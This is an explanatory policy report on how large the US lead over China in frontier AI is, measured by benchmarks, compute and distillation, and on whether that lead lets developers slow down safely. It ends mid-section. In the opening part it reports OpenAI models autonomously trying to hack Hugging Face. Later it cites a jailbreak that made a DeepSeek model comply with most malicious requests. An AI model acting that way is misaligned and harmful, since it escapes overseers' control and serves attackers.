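# Whether a US lead over China makes the AI race less dangerous, and how NATO allies' ambitions affect it

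## What the US lead is and how large it is

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems existing at a given time. Almost all the work of building them happens in the United States and China. A few companies dominate the US work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has many more contenders, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with China's "rotating cast of dozens". Both governments support their own country's efforts. The US government limits the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China (export controls), and the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Some members of NATO, the US-led military alliance of North American and European states, now want frontier systems too.

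Competition in AI becomes a race when each side moves faster than it would alone. The lead is how far ahead the leader is, in months unless another unit is named, and a laggard is a competitor who is behind but still hopes to catch up. Moving faster leaves less time for safety work, and a developer that spends three months testing a model and repairing its protections gives a rival three months to gain ground. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, says that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pushed to release models without prudent checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

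The race increases dangers that AI would pose anyway. Developers may lose control of systems they had no time to study. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models autonomously tried to hack into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Criminals or hostile states may misuse a model released with weak protections. Armed forces may field a system before they understand it; Anthropic expects a regime that gains a new autonomous targeting capability to deploy it in weeks, not years. If AI can shift the balance of power between states, a government that expects to lose out permanently has a reason to act early, through sabotage or even war.

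Many people in US policy conclude that a clear American lead over China makes the AI race less dangerous, because a leader with time to spare can be cautious. Anthropic shares this view and has a commercial interest in it, since it sells frontier AI and the tighter limits on China that it recommends would hold back its competitors. Whether the argument works depends first on what the lead consists of.

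### Four things called the lead

People use "lead" for at least four quantities. One is the number of months between a US model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Another is the difference between US and Chinese models' scores on the same benchmark (a standard test for AI models) on the same day. The third is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which is an input and so only an indirect measure of results. The last is adoption, or how widely a country's businesses, public services and armed forces use AI.

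A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time (anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters). *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached that conclusion, but also put the model about six months behind the best closed American models. China also does well on price. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

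Electricity is another often-cited Chinese advantage, as China generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that more power cannot make up for missing chips.

Adoption is harder to compare. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese models are closing the gap in user numbers, while Anthropic says that businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company ranks model capability as the most important front of the competition, but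 concedes that China could outweigh a deficit in capability by adopting slightly weaker AI faster.

### The gap in months

The most cited estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

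For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the best US model was last at that level or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data end in December 2025.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average, or eight index points; an earlier comparison gave three months and seven points. Nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight when Epoch estimated China's lag, so the China and open-weight estimates largely cover the same developers over different periods. The two lags may diverge because, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

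Government testers at CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. They used nine benchmarks in five fields and a statistical method from school testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as it would for students and exam questions. Two months later, CAISI found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

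The British institute AISI compared only cyber skills. It also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says its test set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

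The newest figures suggest the opposite. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November that the gap could reach nine months. He cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lead vary partly because they count from different dates, so they can differ even when they agree on how capable the models are. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and on Epoch's scores no US model clearly surpassed it until Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November. If a Chinese model matched GPT-5 in April 2026, it would be eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but five months behind under Epoch's rule, which counts from when a US model surpassed GPT-5.

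The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro on a par with US models that were two months old, where CAISI's put it eight months back. CAISI's scores show how that can happen:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
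| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, unpublished | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

On the first three tests, all public, the two models have similar scores. The gap is larger on the hacking challenges and on the two tests whose tasks CAISI regards as uncontaminated, meaning developers are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI has an institutional interest in the result, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out the easiest way to bias the comparison. SPAR Research compared 194 pairs of self-reported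 and independent scores and found that the self-reported ones were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. In the same data, the measured US-China gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

A test of one skill can make the US lead look smaller or larger than it is overall. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was further from it in hacking than overall. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading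 US models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their own choosing, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. This fits the scores, but it is a guess because outsiders have not seen the training data.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability if the frontier jumped in that time. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking in the sense that it matched a February model. Between that model and GLM-5.2, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57 on the browser-flaw test in CAISI's July assessment, against 21 for GLM-5.2. AISI notes that its own estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

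Epoch dates a model by its public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable systems in-house for months, where outsiders can't test them, while Chinese developers seem to rush theirs out. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to the US lead to account for this, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to about nine. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but increasing the figure seems right. The adjustment matters for safety because an unreleased model can already help its developer build the next one.

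Score gaps make good headlines, but they are the least informative of the common figures. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, publishes a series based on LiveBench, a public ranking of models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the Chinese shortfall was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. By October it was 3 percent. The Business Times gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. Stanford University's widely quoted figure of 2.7 percent is also a score gap.

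Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores rise over time, and near the top of a test they rise slowly for everyone. The gap also varies greatly from test to test. The November figures that Ahmed cites from the testing firm Artificial Analysis are 65 against 47, a shortfall of 28 percent.

Epoch's index does allow a rough conversion, because Epoch AI finds that its frontier has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. At that rate eight points are about seven months. At the six points a year that Epoch gives for models without step-by-step reasoning, the same eight points would be 16 months. (The rule that looks back to the last comparable US model yields four months for an average gap of eight points, so even here the answer depends on the method.)

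### The gap in compute

The American advantage is largest in compute. ChinaTalk cites a ratio of about 16 to 1 from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. That figure compares the leading US developers with the Chinese developers and includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic's paper cites another study's ratio of about 11 to 1, which compares the whole of America with China's whole AI sector as they would be if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to US compute. Because the two ratios measure different things, they are not high and low estimates of the same quantity.

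Anthropic also cites a comparison of chip production. The Chinese firm Huawei will make 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, the leading US chip designer, in 2026, and 2 percent as much in 2027. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the US side and, on the Chinese side, every foreign chip that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

Each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so even a large compute advantage produces a fairly short lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-to-1 advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is roughly half that, which the institute attributes mainly to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

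### Wide, narrow or contested

A lead is wide if the leader could spend the time that caution requires and still be ahead afterwards. Seven months is ample for a six-week safety test but too short for a year-long pause. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and describes the present one as "at least several months". If AI begins to speed up AI research, each month of lead will represent a larger gain in capability than before, and so will each month that the leader gives up.

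Uncertainty about the size of the US lead reduces how much of it the US can use in practice. Recent estimates range from about four months to nine. If the US government planned to use six months of its lead for safety work, it could not tell from these estimates whether it would still be ahead of China afterward. A prudent government would plan on the low end of the range.

The US lead is contested because the two countries judge its size differently. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state-run China Daily on 9 October 2026, presented the 3 percent figure as the lowest on record and stressed that a growing number of Chinese developers were matching DeepSeek's advances. CAISI, a US government body, had lent support to the point about the number of developers a year earlier, when it noted growing depth in China's AI sector. Seven weeks after the China Daily article, Ahmed wrote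 of a gap of up to nine months. Bloomberg's own analyst had warned that such rankings shift and that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

Americans disagree among themselves too. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks benchmarks cannot settle the question, because the fear of losing comes as much from China's engineers, power stations and data as from its models. If Qian is right, a longer lead would not by itself make anyone in Washington feel free to slow down.

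## Why a clear leader could afford caution, and what slowing down would cost

The argument that a lead makes the AI race safer has three premises:

1. A lead is spare time. A developer seven months ahead can stop for six and still be in front.
2. Spare time can go to safety work: testing models, protecting them from theft, and alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.
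3. A leader with no fear of losing its place will spend its spare time that way.

The conclusion depends on all three. A country with time to spare might use it to build weapons, and a cautious country might find that its lead was shorter than it thought.

### Aschenbrenner's version and Anthropic's

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to follow quickly once AI systems can build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and he considers that period the most dangerous. Developers might then need to delay for six months to make sure their systems are safe, or move a large part of their compute from capability to alignment. A healthy lead would let them "cash in" some of it to do so.

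Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead. After a six-month delay, a leader with the longer lead would still be 18 months ahead, while one with the shorter lead would be four months behind, so he thinks the latter would race on without any margin for safety. The present US lead falls between these cases. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average, so the same delay would leave about one month.

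He also thinks a lead has to come before any treaty. If a few months' advantage could be decisive, either side could gain enormously by secretly breaking an agreement, and each would fear that the other was about to do so. He therefore wants the United States to offer China a deal only once the United States is clearly winning. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in exchange for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

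Anthropic warns about neck-and-neck racing and wants the US to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says talks with China on safety go best when the US is far ahead. It also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. CAISI found that a common trick for getting past a model's protections made a DeepSeek model comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for US models.

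These figures bear on who should lead, but they are not a reason for the leader to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the US lead is still growing and democracies use the time it gives them to set rules and norms, but nobody gives up any of the lead by slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected the lead to slowing down in a later essay on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In a passage that Qian quotes, he treats the lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible.

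Anthropic has a specific commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks Washington for tighter export controls, a law declaring unauthorised distillation illegal and help selling American AI abroad, each of which would improve its market position. In its favourable scenario, Chinese companies have almost no customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. China Daily called Amodei's pacing proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. However, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic's own defences against distillation may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

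### The arithmetic of spending a lead

If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its normal pace for *T* months, it makes *fT* months' worth of progress instead of *T*. If the follower keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by the difference, *T*(1 − *f*) months. A year at half pace therefore shortens the lead by six months, as much as a complete stop for half a year.

The follower may not keep its pace, because some of its progress may depend on the leader's. Call that share *d*, and assume that it slows in step with the leader. The follower then moves at (1 − *d*) + *df* of its normal pace. Subtracting the leader's progress from the follower's gives the loss of lead:

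$$\text{months of lead lost} = T(1-f)(1-d)$$

If half of the follower's progress comes from the leader (*d* = 0.5), a year at half pace costs three months instead of six. The outcome also depends on the lead at the start, for which recent estimates range from about four months to nine:

| Lead at the start | After a year at half pace, *d* = 0 | After a year at half pace, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
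| 4 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 9 months | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *d*. The formula also assumes that a slowdown by the leader would slow the follower immediately. But Chinese developers could keep learning for a while from models that US companies had already released, so the first months of a slowdown would shrink the US lead more than later months would.

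Dependence also changes what a lag of seven months means. Epoch AI's figure measures how long ago the US was at China's present level. For scaling01, the gap that matters is how long one country takes to match the other's capabilities. If the US stopped completely and *d* were 0.5, Chinese developers would progress at half speed and need 14 months to close the seven-month gap.

### How much China draws from the US

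ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for all the ways Chinese developers progress with fewer resources by staying close behind American ones. The term comes from cycling, where a rider who stays close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the best documented of these. It is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over distillation without permission, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider a breach of their terms of service. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions.

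By September 2026 the numbers were much larger. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. That month, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, US security agencies said distillation significantly shortens Chinese development times and reduces training costs. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had distilled Chinese models extensively.

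Distillation saves so much because frontier developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. They give a model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and let it experiment until it succeeds. American firms spend more than half of their compute on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train its model directly on the successful answers. In one DeepSeek experiment that Hindustan Times describes, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

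Followers also benefit from the leaders' work in other ways. Frontier companies pay a premium for new training data and for the simulated tasks on which models practise, and suppliers often sell the same material months later for far less. Followers can adopt methods that others have already shown to work. They can also read about promising techniques, hear about them from American researchers, or steal them.

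The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects compute alone to give the US a 13-month lead, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. ChinaTalk reports that IFP used the scarce evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that drafting as a whole, which includes distillation, lets them recover somewhat more.

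If the US stopped completely, Chinese developers relying on their own compute would, on IFP's figures, need about 13 months to reach the level where the US had stopped. They would make 6.5 months' worth of progress in that time, so *d* would average 0.5 only until they reached that level. After that, they would move at full pace without American help. If IFP is right, then, distillation can reduce the lead lost to a slowdown by about 6.5 months in total, however long the slowdown lasts.

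Other estimates of China's dependence are similar but rough. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from a think tank aligned with President Trump, treats the steadiness of China's lag as a sign of copying, arguing that a cycle of a few months from distillation to release would explain it better than independent innovation. But a steady ratio of compute could also explain it, and an earlier analysis by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the compute gap was on track to stay the same size.

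There is also evidence that drafting has limits. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found distillation in mainstream industrial use, but *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Straits Times article that carries the review, adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because even a developer that understood a rival's innovation immediately would need months to train a model with it. Epoch also points out that Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little reason to run so many experiments if they could simply copy the results.

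Companies also differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argues that China's big technology firms need it much less than its start-ups do because they have their own data, and notes that Anthropic had not caught any of the big firms doing it. That evidence is now weaker, because ChinaTalk reports a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. ByteDance fits the argument better. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese report paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leader and would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it.

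If the US slowed, the Chinese developer that depended least on the US would matter most. An average *d* of 0.5 is not very reassuring if ByteDance has a *d* of 0.1 and enough compute to reach the frontier.

### Limiting inputs

ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two ways of slowing down. One is to limit what US developers put into their models, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the US would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

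Limiting compute would shorten the US lead by less than one might think. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, which together amount to a 13-month lead, so halving US compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which works out to about four to seven months for each halving. Both results assume a one-off cut, after which US compute grows as fast as before. A freeze on US compute would shorten the lead further with every month that China's compute grew.

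The progress lost by limiting automated AI research is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much AI speeds up that research. If the speed-up is small, a ban would sacrifice little progress but also achieve little. If it is large, a ban would address the main danger, but the US would give up its fastest source of progress while China remained free to use it.

### Delaying releases

US companies could also keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, US regulation is heading in this direction. Delaying releases does not count as pacing, because capability would keep growing inside the companies.

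Suppose drafting, or learning from released US models, saves Chinese developers six months, and US companies delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the American and Chinese products available to customers would narrow at first, but the gap between the best models that exist in each country would probably last and might even widen. A company could combine release delays with limits on inputs, so that the lead gained from the delays helped offset the lead lost to the limits.

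Delaying a model's release for longer protects the public from misuse if the model's safeguards are weak. The delay does less about dangers inside the company, where staff may already be using the model to build the next one. Longer release delays therefore do almost nothing to reduce the risk from recursive self-improvement.

US developers would lose sales during the delay, but ChinaTalk does not expect all of that revenue to go to China. Chinese companies would have a long way to grow, since the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that favours slowing down if safety requires it.

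ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people believe, and could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. The essay *America First* draws a similar conclusion from US developers' own claims. If Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as these developers say, it does not follow that they could take the lead once public American models improved more slowly.

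The way China divides compute among its AI projects could undermine this reasoning. AI Futures Project notes that the compute available to a single project matters, and that both countries spread theirs over many companies. If China concentrated its compute better than the US did, it could catch up or even take the lead without having more compute in total.

### If the US cuts off distillation

American companies are trying to stop distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Rivals' dependence on distillation is one of the things that would let the US slow down without losing much of its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and run automatic checks for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at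 recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic has also begun to charge for suspicious requests that its model refuses to answer, so that failed attempts cost money.

These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through proxies abroad. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions. Coding is especially hard to protect because the customer has to see the code, and often the steps the model took to write it. The follower can run the code, keep what works and train on that. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive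 to distil and that the government may need broader policies.

Successful defences would make a slowdown safer at first. If half of China's progress depended on American models and it lost access to them, Chinese developers would fall to half pace whatever the US did. The US could then slow to half pace too and keep its seven-month lead. Once Chinese developers had adapted and were progressing on their own, *d* would be zero, and every further month of delay would take a full month off the US lead. The best time for the US to slow down would therefore be soon after China lost access.

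Ahmed describes signs of such a moment in November 2026. Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, Z.ai had reportedly pushed back its releases, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new defences. If the gap grows to nine months, as he says it might, the US would have more time for caution than most estimates have suggested so far.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

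Most safety legislation would burden developers much less than a year at half pace would. In 2025 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of the main US proposals, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the testing at about $25 million per model, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training might cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of the training cost. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

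A tenfold advantage in compute would then shrink to about 9.8 to 1. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one or two years, so the lead would shrink by three to six days. His estimate is informal, and he considers himself an AI safety advocate. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the lead would shrink by only a month or two.

David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, takes the opposite view. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". That is a serious argument against a long pause, but a weak one against rules that cause a few days' delay. Alexander adds that Sacks has worked to loosen chip controls, and that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American compute advantage to about 2 to 1. By the same conversion, a fall from 10 to 1 would shorten the US lead by eight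 to 17 months.

Alexander is not sure that safety rules slow the US relative to China. Rules on the security of data centres also keep out Chinese spies, and tracking where chips go would make it harder to smuggle them. He worries more about laws that burden every business using AI, since he expects China to compete mainly on applications.

### Objections

Many critics doubt that a country can build a long lead by going faster. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but o1 showed that letting a model reason at length before answering was worth the investment. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

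The same formula applies to speeding up. If half of China's progress comes from the US, a year at one and a half times the normal pace adds three months to the American lead instead of six. China's gains from US progress therefore weaken the case for speeding up now to be careful later, and they mean the US would lose less of its lead by slowing down now. A lasting lead is still possible. Arbel and Tokson concede that some countries have kept theirs for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. That suggests the US can hold its advantage in chips longer than its advantage in methods.

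The premise about motives is weaker. Aschenbrenner himself argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American military technology was against Iraq in the Gulf War. A government that believed him would have a strong reason not to slow down. He answers that a leader certain of victory could offer its rival a generous settlement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a country can win in this sense, because the loser can always catch up later unless the winner conquers it, destroys its ability to do AI research or threatens it with annihilation.

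Neither version of the argument sets a point at which the leader must begin to slow down. Aschenbrenner gives six months as an example, and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months are a target for the size of the lead. Qian therefore fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. A government could answer this objection by stating in advance how many months of its lead it would give up, and for what purpose.

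Even with a large national lead, individual US companies may have no time to spare, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. Arbel and Tokson note that developers trade places in the rankings every month. A company that paused for six months could stay ahead of every Chinese developer and still lose its customers to an American one. Common rules for all US developers would solve this problem. A wider lead over China might make such rules easier to pass, but they would still be needed.

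This arithmetic assumes a normal pace of progress, which recursive self-improvement could change. If Chinese developers achieved it while the US was holding back, and their pace doubled while the American pace halved, a seven-month lead would be gone in less than five months. Arbel and Tokson think returns would diminish and chips, factories and electricity would limit progress, so whoever started second could soon catch up. But Aschenbrenner thinks systems far stronger than human-level ones could follow them within a few months. If he is right, the US would lose the most ground by pausing just when he most wants it to pause.

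Theft could end a lead suddenly. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal a model's weights (its trained parameters) and use them to automate its own AI research. If it then took fewer precautions, it could overtake the country that built the model. Delaying releases would make theft more damaging, because a company would hold a model that nobody else has for months. Protecting the weights uses up some of the lead, as alignment work does, but it also helps preserve the rest.

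## What race models say about wide, narrow and contested leads

Whether a leader can be cautious without losing its lead depends partly on how the laggard responds. Researchers study this with race models, in which each competitor chooses how much care to take, knowing that its rival is choosing too. They look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no competitor could do better by changing its own choice alone. Such models can't forecast what the US or China will do. But a modeller has to write down every assumption, so when two models give different results about leads, researchers can find out why.

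### How far ahead a leader needs to be

Most later work builds on the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

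A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how bad the rival's win is for that team. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret *e* = 0.4 to mean that a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that would prefer a disaster to losing.

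Now take two teams that both know the gap between their capabilities, *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s* and the laggard gets 1 − *e* if it is. The laggard therefore cuts corners if

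$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. This is the result Armstrong and colleagues report.

| Gap *D* | Leader's safety at *e* = 0.9 | Risk of disaster | Leader's safety at *e* = 0.45 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.22 | 78% |
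| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

In an exact tie, the formula gives no safety at all.

The gap here is in units of safety, not months. A gap of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still finish level with a rival that took none. As a rough illustration, suppose complete safety would add a year to development. A seven-month lead is then a gap of 0.58, which at *e* = 0.9 gives the leader a safety of 0.65. A four-month lead gives 0.37, and a nine-month lead gives 0.83. If complete safety added only six months, a seven-month lead would be enough to achieve it. Nobody knows how much time complete safety would add, so nobody can say which case applies to the United States.

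Enmity matters as much as the lead, since halving enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety as doubling the gap. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause" by which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half of those profits, and the companies regard that money going to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.9 then falls to about 0.56 by their formula, and a leader with a gap of 0.45 chooses a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits could work the same way if China believed the offer.

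This supports the argument that a clear lead makes the race safer, but only if the leader wants to win safely, as the leader in the model does. Armstrong and colleagues assume this goal, so their model can't test whether a government with time to spare would use it for something else.

### Whether it helps to know the gap

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. Teams may know everybody's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. The last case can arise because researchers may know exactly what resources they have and still have no idea how hard the problem is.

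In the model each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill counts for much more than skipping precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 0.9, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 44% | 0% |
| Only their own | 65% | 30% |
| Everybody's | 63% | 38% |

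In both columns, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team in that position gives itself an even chance of winning, and every precaution it drops makes its own victory more dangerous. Two teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Whether it is safer for teams to know everything or only their own capability depends on the values used in the model.

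These averages cover both wide and narrow gaps. At *µ* = 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.56. A leader who knows the gap chooses a higher level only if the gap is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of cases. Accurate public benchmarks could therefore make the United States more careful if its lead is wide and less careful if it is narrow.

### When the laggard can deploy first

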